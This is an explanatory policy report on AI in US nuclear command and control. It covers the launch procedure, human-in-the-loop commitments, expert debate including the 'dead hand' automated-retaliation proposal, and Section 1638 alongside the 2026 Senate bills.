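# AI in Nuclear Command and Control: Laws, Directives and Official Promises

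## How a nuclear launch is decided and what kinds of commitment govern it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that a nuclear-armed state uses to warn of attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass on orders. By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on NC3 (2025), the United States runs about 250 such systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernizing them to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

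Armed forces are adding artificial intelligence to many of their operations, possibly including nuclear ones. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have all said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have issued similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). What such a statement can prevent depends on which step of a launch might be handed to software, and on whether the statement is a law, an order or only a public promise.

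### From warning to launch

The main official account of the US launch procedure is *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters. The chapter does not mention AI, so statements here about what AI could do at each stage are inferences from the tasks, not descriptions of software in service. The procedure must meet two requirements, which Cortino and Murphy (2026) call "always/never" in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without such an order.

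A decision made under attack begins with warning. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars then track the missile. Computers combine these reports with intelligence and display the results. Officers confirm by voice with the sensor sites that the displays are right. AI could distinguish real launches from other sources of heat, or track more objects at once. Every later stage depends on this warning, although an error in it would not by itself launch a weapon.

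Assessment is the judgment of whether an attack is really under way. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, makes that judgment for North America. The commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, makes it for everywhere else. The system looks for the same event in two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. An AI model could give the commander a probability that the attack is real. But if one model interprets both the satellite and radar data, a single flaw could corrupt both interpretations, and the two sources would no longer be independent checks on each other.

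The assessment then goes to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in an emergency conference, where military leaders also explain the options. Many of these are war plans prepared in advance, reportedly kept in a book inside the case that a military aide carries near the President. Planners judge each option partly by its "damage expectancy", which is the probability that a weapon arrives multiplied by the probability of damage on arrival. They calculate the probability of arrival by multiplying the weapon's reliability, its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch and its chance of getting through defenses.

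With invented values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9 for the four probabilities, damage expectancy is about 0.69. If a program lowers the estimated chance of surviving an enemy strike from 0.9 to 0.5, damage expectancy falls to about 0.38, and the case for firing before the enemy's warheads land looks much stronger. The program has then changed the advice without choosing an option or sending an order.

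The President alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority, the President may seek advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the US coast perhaps half that. After allowing for detection, briefing and transmission, some analysts estimate that the President would have fewer than 10 minutes to take in the warning, weigh the options and choose. Software could rank the options or recommend one, but its output would still be advice. The United States has never adopted a policy of “no first use”, and a President considering a first strike could have far longer to decide.

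Once the President has chosen, officials must confirm that the order is authentic. The President gives the Pentagon personal codes, reportedly from a card carried at all times, and command centers send the order to silos, submarines and bombers as an emergency action message. AI could look for signs of a faked voice or a corrupted transmission, or find a working link through a damaged network. But software that could itself compose a message that crews accept as genuine would have the practical power to launch, regardless of who held the legal authority.

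When the crews receive the message, they launch the weapons that the chosen plan calls for. AI could adjust the timing of flights or reassign a target when a missile fails. If software also took over the crews' own actions, it would remove the last step that requires a person to act before a weapon is launched. The crews are a safeguard against false orders more than against unwise ones. Military law obliges them to follow legal orders from competent authority. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

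### Decision support, authority and the loop

Decision support is software that gathers, filters or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. Authority to launch is the power to make the order take effect. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if every person in the chain did nothing. If the software only supports a decision, no weapon would be launched.

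The two main terms in this debate differ in what happens if nobody acts. With a **human in the loop**, the system cannot take the action unless a person chooses and authorizes it. With a **human on the loop**, the system can act by itself while a person watches, and the action goes ahead unless that person stops it.

Both phrases are more common in the debate on conventional weapons, and even there their meanings are imprecise. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) matches them only roughly to the Pentagon's own categories of “semi-autonomous” and “operator-supervised” weapons. The same weapon can fit either description. Anduril, a US arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop because the drone can complete a mission by itself, but in the field the operator reportedly still makes the final decision on each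 target. NC3 software could be just as ambiguous, since a single setting might determine whether a program waits for approval or proceeds unless someone objects.

The phrases also don't specify which human must be involved. A launch involves the President, the officers who send the message and the crews who act on it. A government could keep a person at the last step while software had in effect picked the option. Human approval can also become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, and a ten-minute deadline leaves little time to question that output.

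### The kinds of commitment

Congress can take positions that differ widely in legal force. The weakest is a “sense of Congress”, a clause that states an opinion. It requires nothing, even in an enacted law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Sense of” Resolutions and Provisions* (2016), although agencies watch such clauses as an early sign that a binding statute may follow. A statement of policy declares what US policy is, usually without imposing a duty, a penalty or a funding limit; Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 is one. A statutory prohibition forbids an act, or forbids spending money on it.

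In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of such a prohibition, which would bar AI and autonomous systems from any “decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon”, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Committee approval does not make the text law, and the legislative process has been slow. Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. On October 22, 2026, the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to put limits on military AI into that year's defense act.

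Directives change much faster. A directive is an order from a president or department head that binds subordinates, and the same office can revise it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, is addressed to the Secretary of War (the Secretary of Defense's newer title), the Director of National Intelligence and other senior officials. President Trump rescinded and replaced the Biden administration's memorandum NSM-25 with one signature on June 5, 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026).

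Departments can change their rules nearly as quickly. The Pentagon's chief information officer approved new rules for AI-assisted software on August 31, 2026, effective September 8, MeriTalk reported in *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Older directives may also become less stable. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told senators in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, “absolutely needs updating”. He also said he believed such policies would change more often, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

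Governments have so far relied on weaker instruments for their commitments to other countries. A public assurance is an official statement to other states or the public about what a government will do, and it has no legal force of its own. In a joint statement, such as the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024, leaders state the same position together. A UN General Assembly resolution can carry the votes of many states, but on matters like this the Assembly can only make recommendations. Cortino and Murphy conclude that no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association noted in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to enforce the principle either. There is therefore no agreed procedure for verification, which means gathering evidence that lets others judge whether a state is keeping its commitment.

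| Commitment | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who can change it, and how fast | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of Congress | One or both houses, in a resolution or as a clause in a bill | Nobody | Either house can express a new opinion at any time | No legal penalty; perhaps a binding law later |
| Statement of policy | Congress, in an enacted law | The executive branch in principle, usually without a specific duty | Congress, by a new law; usually months or longer | Criticism, hearings, possible budget cuts |
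| Statutory prohibition | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | The executive branch, including the President, within constitutional limits | Congress, by a new law; usually months or longer, unless the ban has an end date | The act is unlawful; officials may face discipline or prosecution, depending on the statute |
| Directive | The President or a department head | Subordinates of that office | The same office or a higher one; within a day if it wishes | Discipline for subordinates; none for the office that issued it |
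| Public assurance | A government or a senior official | Nobody in law | The same government, at once and even silently | Loss of trust, protests |
| Joint statement by leaders | Two or more heads of state or government | Normally nobody in law | Any party can abandon it at once | Protest; the other side may drop its own promise |
| UN General Assembly resolution | Member states, by vote | Nobody in law; it recommends | The Assembly, by a new resolution, usually at a yearly session | Criticism in the Assembly and elsewhere |

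### A worked example

Suppose the Defense Department plans a backup program for a surprise attack. If the sensors report incoming missiles and nobody at the command posts responds for ten minutes, the program composes and sends a valid emergency action message without any person choosing or approving that particular launch.

A sense of Congress against automated launch would not be legally binding, so a program manager could keep signing contracts for an automated launch system. A cautious department might still drop the project because it could expect a binding law to follow.

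A statement of policy would make the project harder to defend. Department lawyers would have to explain how the project fits declared US policy. Members of Congress could criticize it at hearings, but the work could continue unless they cut the next year's funding.

A statutory prohibition would stop this program if its wording covered it. If the ban covers only the use of AI to decide on a launch, the department could argue that building and testing are not use, and that a timer with a fixed rule is not AI. The Senate committee's draft partly answers the second argument, since it covers autonomy as well as AI. A ban on spending would take effect earlier. If Congress barred spending any money to develop a system that can send a launch order without a person, even the first contract would be illegal, and an official who knowingly signed it could face prosecution under the Antideficiency Act,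 the law against spending money that Congress has not made available.

The President could waive either ban only if the statute allowed it. A President might object that the ban intrudes on the powers of the commander in chief. That objection seems weak for a program designed to launch without a presidential order, though its supporters could reply that the President gave the order in advance by switching the program on.

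A presidential directive would constrain the Defense Department much more effectively than it would constrain the President. If the President has ordered that a human stay in the loop for every launch, the Secretary of Defense must cancel any program that would remove the human, and an officer who continues the program is disobeying an order. But a President who wants the program can issue a new directive allowing it the same day, possibly in secret.

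A public assurance would not change the department's legal position, but it would give opponents inside the government an argument. Diplomats, for example, could warn that the program makes the country's word worthless. If the President had made the promise jointly with another leader, that leader could protest or withdraw the matching pledge. If the General Assembly had passed a resolution, any member state could raise the matter at the United Nations. But foreign governments can react only to a program they know about, and the department would have good reason to classify this one.

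With a small change in the design, the wording of the promise also matters. If the program announces its message and sends it unless an officer presses a stop key within 60 seconds, a human is on the loop but not in it, so the design breaks a promise to keep a human in the loop. A government that had promised only "human control" could claim that the stop key satisfies its promise. If the program instead drafts the message and waits for an officer with an authenticated presidential order to release it, the program is providing decision support. An ordinary promise of human control does not prohibit this, even if another program recommended the strike.

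## Three views of what the commitments are worth

Specialists disagree about what a promise of human control is worth when it still allows software to recommend a strike. Some think a plain public promise is well worth having. Others, mostly in the Pentagon or close to it, trust the military's own controls and worry more that useful AI will arrive too slowly. Arms control advocates reply that the promise doesn't cover some of the most dangerous uses of AI, and they want binding limits on those. Some specialists hold more than one of these views, including the analyst Paul Scharre, who praises the promises but opposes much of what they permit.

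### A plain public pledge

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary US federal advisory body, made an early case for a pledge. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, NSCAI urged the United States to “clearly and publicly affirm” its existing policy that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The commission wanted the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic public account of its nuclear policy, and the Biden administration included a version in the October 2022 review.

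The pledge is appealing partly because the United States would give up nothing it wanted, since only the President could authorize nuclear use anyway. The pledge would also still allow AI in NC3. The commission thought AI should help with early warning and launch detection, and with combining reports from several sensors to weed out false alarms.

The commission hoped that, in return, rivals would have less reason to fear an AI-enabled surprise attack and more reason to make the same pledge. It admitted that nobody could verify such promises. It still expected them to help because it saw a “classic prisoner's dilemma,” in which a country has less incentive to build a risky automated system if it is confident that others are not building one.

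The commission's argument works only if a government would rather do without the system but fears being the only one without it. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by building whatever the other does, so reassurance is useless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a government values the outcome at 3 if neither side builds, 2 if it alone builds, 1 if both build and 0 if only the rival builds. If it puts the chance that the rival abstains at p, then abstaining is worth 3p on average, and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Abstaining is better whenever p is above one half. A pledge that raised the government's estimate of p from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore change its decision from building to abstaining, even without inspections.

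The argument fails for a government whose leaders trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order. They might want the system whatever the rival did. The commission conceded in a footnote that a political agreement would probably not change such a government's mind. Offering one would at least draw attention to the government's dangerous behavior.

The commission also wanted Washington to raise AI in its existing strategic security talks with Russia and to set up similar talks with China, which had resisted them for nearly a decade. Chinese experts had recently taken an active part in unofficial meetings on the safety of military AI, which the commission read as a possible sign of official interest. Official talks might later produce practical confidence-building measures, although the commission's proposals for such measures concerned autonomous weapons in general.

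The commission was much more skeptical of promises about conventional weapons. It opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons because Russian or Chinese commitments “likely would be empty ones”, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. The two positions are compatible if states have their own reasons to avoid automated nuclear launch but badly want autonomous drones. The commission was unsure of the first condition, saying it did not know whether Russia and China shared American concerns.

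Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, defended the pledges four years later in a debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), he called the posture review's promise “excellent” and China's agreement to human control “a huge diplomatic win”. He thought the next step was to work out what the words meant in practice, including through internal guidance on where the military may and may not use AI.

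Some supporters would rather start with a soft commitment than a treaty. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in 2019 that he disliked the phrase “arms control” for what was largely a commercial technology. He was more interested in international rules and norms, “at least as a starting point”, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat take a similarly gradual view in Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), calling the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on the subject a constructive step, although several nuclear-armed states voted against it.

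### The military's existing controls

The leaders of US Strategic Command mainly describe AI as something they need more of. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told an intelligence conference in Omaha in October 2024 that AI gives “decision advantage” and strengthens deterrence. Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) reports that data was the obstacle. The command had “a long way to go” in bringing its data together, and incompatible formats and long timelines were holding it back.

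“We must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us,” Cotton said of launch decisions in the same speech, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* also covered. But he gave an unusual reason for keeping a human in the loop, saying it would “maximize the adoption of these capabilities”. Arms control advocates want human control to limit AI, while Cotton also thought it would allow the military to use more of it.

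Cotton said less about what the software would do. Strategic Command was developing “AI-enabled, human led, decision support tools” for complex situations with little time. 404 Media's *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* quotes that phrase and complains of vague buzzwords. In November 2024 Cotton tried to reassure an audience at CSIS by citing *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a computer called WOPR controls the US arsenal. He said his headquarters had no WOPR and never would, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024).

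By March 2026, Admiral Richard Correll, who leads the command, had said in a statement to a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning “are now integral” to its mission and help it interpret “vast data streams”. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the statement as evidence of how fast the technology is spreading.

Cotton and Correll were arguing for AI, but neither argued against new rules in these statements. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who runs a consulting company, came closer to doing so when she debated Scharre at CSIS. She said AI suits “just about the entire NC3 system”, except for the automated release of weapons, though she admitted to exaggerating a little for the occasion.

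Mineiro said that a debate about whether to let AI into NC3 comes too late, because engineers already use it to design the chips in NC3 hardware and missile-warning systems already use it to process images and signals. She also wanted AI for war games, exercises and force planning, and noted that the US nuclear weapons agency has long invested in supercomputers to model the effects of its weapons.

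Her most important argument was that machines are good at spotting patterns and working out flight paths, so each minute that software saves on processing gives the President another minute to think. If the President would otherwise have ten minutes, saving two would give them a fifth more time to decide.

Mineiro's limits were somewhat unclear. She first described the exception as automated release with humans not "on the loop". Taken literally, that limit would allow a system to fire unless someone stopped it. She was much stricter later, saying that AI could not replace human judgment and that she did not want generative AI helping to compose the response to an attack.

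She trusted the Pentagon to stay within such limits. She said nuclear command was the one area where she would never accept risk, and that since leaving the department she had become "much more optimistic" about its ability to adopt new technology responsibly. But she conceded that she had no easy answer to automation bias. When the moderator, Heather Williams, asked whether anyone could always trace who was responsible for a faulty AI input, she said no.

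Others share her confidence in the Pentagon's procedures, at least for conventional weapons. The NSCAI commissioners judged that existing procedures could ensure safe and reliable autonomous weapons, but they were considering the laws of war and did not address NC3. Shanahan praised the Pentagon's rigor in testing and said he did not see the same approach in Russia or China. But he made an exception for nuclear command, which he called “one area where I pause”. His center was starting with safer jobs, such as predicting helicopter engine breakdowns.

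The case against further rules has to be pieced together from these statements. Much of NC3 already uses AI, and there is no agreed definition of the term. Mineiro joked that the hundred or so people in the room had at least 200 definitions. A law restricting "AI" in nuclear command could therefore cover signal-processing software that has worked for years, and lawyers might have to review every upgrade while rivals continued to advance. Cotton believed that the United States was ahead but had to "maintain and expand that lead". On this reasoning, a broad rule would delay improvements to warning systems and add little protection against automated launch, which the military says it doesn't want.

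### The outlier: automated retaliation

A few people do want an automated response, or at least the option of one. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving presidents too little time to respond, perhaps six minutes in some cases, and that deterrence would fail if an enemy believed it could strike before the President acted. They suggested that the United States might need an “automated strategic response system”. The President would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and the system would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out.

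The title refers to the Soviet Perimeter system, which could launch the remaining missiles if an attack killed the leadership. Lowther and McGiffin said their system would go well beyond a dead man's switch because it would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming attack. But they also wrote that AI was “no panacea” and discussed three alternatives: forces that could survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on warning, and putting rivals under the same time pressure to push them into arms control. They said their main concern, whichever remedy the country chose, was that current plans did not account for the shrinking time for decisions.

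Five years later, they described the idea in more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A new president would work with advisers to choose a response to each possible attack. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the preselected response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorize that response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on how to interpret the sensor data, and a person would step in if they disagreed. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

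Lowther and McGiffin say this avoids giving AI decision-making authority, because the President has already decided. Manual mode is decision support, but automatic mode has no human in the loop, because nobody authorizes the particular launch when it happens.

The 2019 article drew quick replies. Shanahan replied, “No. We do not.” Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the plan as giving AI control over the launch button. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, wanted a more informed argument than “Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets”.

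O'Brien (2019) gave the most detailed rebuttal in *Whither Skynet?*, denying that the threat had changed so much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but it is slower over a long flight, so leaders would get more warning. Its Poseidon torpedo could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in landlocked Nebraska. Submarines with cruise missiles had already threatened Washington for decades.

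O'Brien also doubted that a machine could cope with the evidence in a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player can always see where the pieces are, whereas an enemy in a nuclear crisis would feed false data to the sensors and then start destroying them. O'Brien preferred cheaper ways to keep a president in command, such as mobile command posts or restored midair refueling for the next Air Force One.

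Yet O'Brien was enthusiastic about AI in intelligence work. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but its analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that made such connections quickly could be invaluable. O'Brien concluded that AI should be a “decision-aid, not the decision-maker itself”, which is close to what Cotton said five years later.

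### Binding limits that reach further

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, thinks that distinction leaves too much out. He told a gathering of Nobel laureates in Italy on July 14, 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was necessary but “clearly insufficient”. “Changeable national policies and executive orders are inadequate,” he added. He was objecting both to what the pledges cover and to how weakly they bind.

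Kimball argues that AI could make nuclear war more likely without sending a launch order. Algorithms might offer a President a menu of "adaptive targeting" options during an attack, when stress would make a leader prone to automation bias. Some of the dangers arise well before an attack. If AI lets one country track another's missiles and submarines continuously, the second country may doubt that its forces would survive, and may build more of them or strike first. A pledge about who authorizes a launch does not cover this use of AI.

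Kimball and Cotton differ most clearly over joining nuclear and conventional systems. Cotton said AI would allow “more effective integration” of the two and so strengthen deterrence. Kimball fears that an enemy's attack on a conventional network would look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal, or that a faulty setting in software meant for conventional operations could lead to accidental nuclear use.

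Scharre gives a technical reason for limiting decision support. He said in the CSIS debate that an AI system might be right 80 or 90 percent of the time, which is good enough for many jobs but not for the always/never standard that nuclear forces must meet. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. It could perform well for years in peacetime, earn its users' trust and then fail in the first real crisis. He liked Mineiro's aim of buying time, but wondered whether leaders who were unsure about an algorithm's warning would be more confused. Scharre did not call for a treaty or a statute, so he supports Kimball's account of the danger more clearly than Kimball's remedy.

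Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states commit, through coordinated action or a binding agreement, to keep human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They would also build “firebreaks” into their command systems to block any step toward nuclear use without human approval. AI that helps with early warning would have to be physically disconnected from launch authority. Under an ordinary pledge, a program that interprets radar could share a network with the program that composes launch messages, as long as a person had to press a key. Kimball would disconnect them so that a fault or an intruder in the first program could not reach the second.

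He would also bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans, or new targets once a nuclear war had begun. This goes well beyond the Senate committee's draft ban. His proposal still might not cover a program that only changes the estimated chance of US missiles surviving an attack, since such a program selects no target.

Governments would report regularly to a standing group of experts on the AI in their nuclear command systems and on what they had done to make it safe. Kimball also wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, and he wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which create a deadline of a few minutes. Lowther and McGiffin propose almost the opposite, using automation to meet that deadline.

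Negotiations about AI alone are unlikely to produce any of this. Kimball proposes that the five recognized nuclear powers first freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers, which he puts at fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China, and about 96 for France and Britain together. Other countries could check the freeze fairly easily from a distance, and he hopes it would improve conditions for talks on AI and disarmament.

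### Common ground and disputed questions

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that AI should not make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) describes a growing international consensus on this. Even Lowther and McGiffin want a president to choose the responses, although they would let a machine carry them out. Participants also widely agree that AI has some place in or around the nuclear forces. Scharre did not object to using it to design chips or fly aircraft, and Kimball's firebreaks would be pointless if no AI were helping with early warning. The critics of the pledges do not want governments to withdraw them, and the Arms Control Association calls the pledges "meaningful first steps".

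The disagreements come down to questions that are mostly about facts:

- Do US laws and orders already prevent the military from handing a launch to software, and how easily could a president undo them? Mineiro's trust in the Pentagon is easier to share if the rules are strict and durable.
- Do the nuclear-armed states promise the same thing? The commission's hope of mutual reassurance depends on Washington, Moscow and Beijing ruling out roughly the same systems.
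- Can a President with a few minutes to decide judge a machine's advice independently? If not, Kimball's case for limits on targeting software is much stronger.
- Would limits on decision support make warning slower or worse? Kimball's ban on AI in target selection would affect planning far more than warning, so the cost depends heavily on where a rule draws the line.
- Could anyone check a promise of human control without learning how to attack the system? The commission thought such promises unverifiable in 2021, while Kimball's reporting plan would at least give outsiders something to question.
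- Do governments keep promises like this when nobody can check them? They may keep humans in charge because they fear accidents and want to hold on to their own power, in which case the pledge is cheap but may not change much.

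## What US law says about AI and nuclear launch

The main US law on AI and nuclear launch is Section 1638, a short clause in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. Congress passes such an act every year to set military policy and authorize most defense spending. Section 1638 states a policy against letting AI weaken nuclear safeguards, but it does not prohibit anything. In 2026 several senators proposed bans, and the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 act included one version. That act had not become law as of early December 2026.

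### Section 1638, clause by clause

Only the first half of the section is a statement of congressional opinion, although the heading begins with the words "Sense of Congress". Subsection (b) is labeled "Statement of policy" in the full text, which the AGORA database of AI laws reprints as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. A heading can help a court interpret unclear wording, but it doesn't override the text below it.

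Subsection (a) only states Congress's opinion, which is mostly favorable to AI. Congress sees opportunities to use AI to make strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure, to plan more efficiently and so reduce collateral damage, and to model how weapons work as part of maintaining the stockpile. It also warns, using the strongest verb in the section, that "particular care must be taken" so that AI doesn't make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

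Subsection (b) makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress names three things that AI might damage: how weapons work, the checks that messages from command authorities are genuine, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

In a US statute, "should" normally expresses advice, whereas "shall" imposes a duty. "Compromise" also leaves a lot to judgment, and Congress did not define AI, safeguards or compromise. Congress objected only to AI that weakens safeguards, and in practice the Defense Department judges whether it does. An engineer with good test results could argue that automating a step makes the safeguards stronger. That argument would not matter if Congress had barred AI from the step, because the ban would apply however well the software worked.

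"Positive human actions" is more demanding. It most naturally means that a person must do something to make the launch happen, and that failing to object is not enough. A system with a human on the loop, which fires unless someone stops it, would therefore conflict with the policy. So would the automatic mode of Lowther and McGiffin's "dead hand". Even if the President has already decided by choosing the responses in advance, this clause concerns executing the decision, and in automatic mode nobody acts at that stage.

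The same wording barely restricts the earlier stages. Congress assumed that the President would decide and did not address how. Software could interpret the warning, rank the options and recommend a strike without violating the principle, as long as people then carried out the order.

Congress can back its provisions with reporting requirements or budget cuts when it wants to. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026), the same fiscal 2025 act requires the Pentagon to report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. In the next year's act, Congress required written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would cut the Air Force secretary's travel budget by 15 percent until the service delivers a plan for sustaining its Minuteman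 III missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026).

Section 1638 has no reporting duty, funding limit or penalty. The lack of a reporting duty may matter most, because much of NC3 is secret and Congress has no regular occasion to ask what software the Pentagon has added. Committees can still demand briefings. A reporting duty also achieves little unless someone follows up on it: as of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set up a committee on advanced AI that was due by April 1.

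### What campaigners claimed for it

Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that final authorization now "remains firmly under human control". Its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, said there had previously been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems". The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* similarly described the section as a statement "directing that nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control".

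These descriptions overstate the text. Section 1638 does not contain the words "human control", and the campaigners turned "should" into "must". Congress also did not assign the final authorization to a human in this section, which assumes the authority the President already had. Encode was wrong to call this the first US policy on AI in NC3, since the 2022 posture review had already promised human control. Gandhi's claim is more defensible if it means that no earlier statute dealt specifically with AI in nuclear weapons.

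Courts have given little force to language of this kind. In *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court considered a law declaring that people with developmental disabilities had a right to appropriate treatment. It held that Congress had expressed a preference and created no enforceable right. In *Yang v. California Department of Social Services* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a sense of Congress that Hmong veterans of the Vietnam War "should" count as veterans for certain welfare benefits did not entitle them to food stamps. The plaintiffs in both cases had a personal stake, but it is hard to think of anyone who could show a court a personal injury from a breach of Section 1638.

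Presidents have also claimed the freedom to treat statements of policy in laws as advice. When George W. Bush signed the Syria Accountability Act in 2003, he said the executive branch would construe its policy statements as advisory. He relied on the President's power over foreign affairs, and a later president could similarly rely on the power of the commander in chief. Presidents have had little reason to do so over Section 1638, because the leaders of Strategic Command say they oppose automated launch anyway.

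Section 1638 still has value because it is harder to undo than a sentence in the posture review. If Congress later passes a ban with unclear wording, lawyers could cite the section as evidence of what Congress was trying to protect. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to extend the policy to every strategic decision about escalating a conflict.

### Attempts at a real prohibition

A stronger bill preceded Section 1638. In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, the only Republican of the four, proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. The bill defined this as human control over the targets and over the time, place and manner of use.

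The bill would have barred spending only on the use of such a system, so the Pentagon could have argued that it was free to build one. Congress did not pass the bill. Encode credits two of its sponsors, Markey and Lieu, with helping to pass Section 1638 the following year, but that section does not bar any spending.

Senators returned to the subject in 2026, partly because of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on June 2, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on June 8. The three bills, all from Democrats, would each ban some nuclear use of AI, but at different steps of a launch.

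Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". That covers sending the order and firing the missiles, but not using AI to help decide whether to launch. Her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026) claims more than this, saying the bill ensures that "the decision to launch nuclear weapons rests solely with the Commander-in-Chief". It also says the bill's safeguards would apply from development and testing onward, although the nuclear clause bars only "using" AI.

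In another respect, "execution" may be too broad. Software that finds a working radio link for a genuine presidential order arguably helps execute the launch, and so does software that guides the missile. A strict reading would make it harder to meet the requirement that the forces can always carry out such an order, and it would not make an unauthorized launch less likely.

Coons and Reed would instead forbid the Secretary of Defense to use AI or autonomy "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon". This clearly covers a machine that decides to launch, but it may not cover one that carries out the President's order without crews, because the President has already made the decision.

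The word "for" is also ambiguous. On a narrow reading, AI may not make the decision. On a broad reading, nobody may use AI in making it, which would rule out a program that recommends a strike and perhaps one that estimates whether an attack is real. The sponsors' summary in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) supports the broad reading, since it says the bill would prevent the use of AI for "nuclear decision making". The rest of the bill supports the narrow reading, since it sets a department policy to "maximize uses" of AI as far as practicable. A court or a Pentagon lawyer would probably prefer the narrow reading, because the broad one would disrupt warning systems that already use AI, and Congress would normally make such a large change explicitly.

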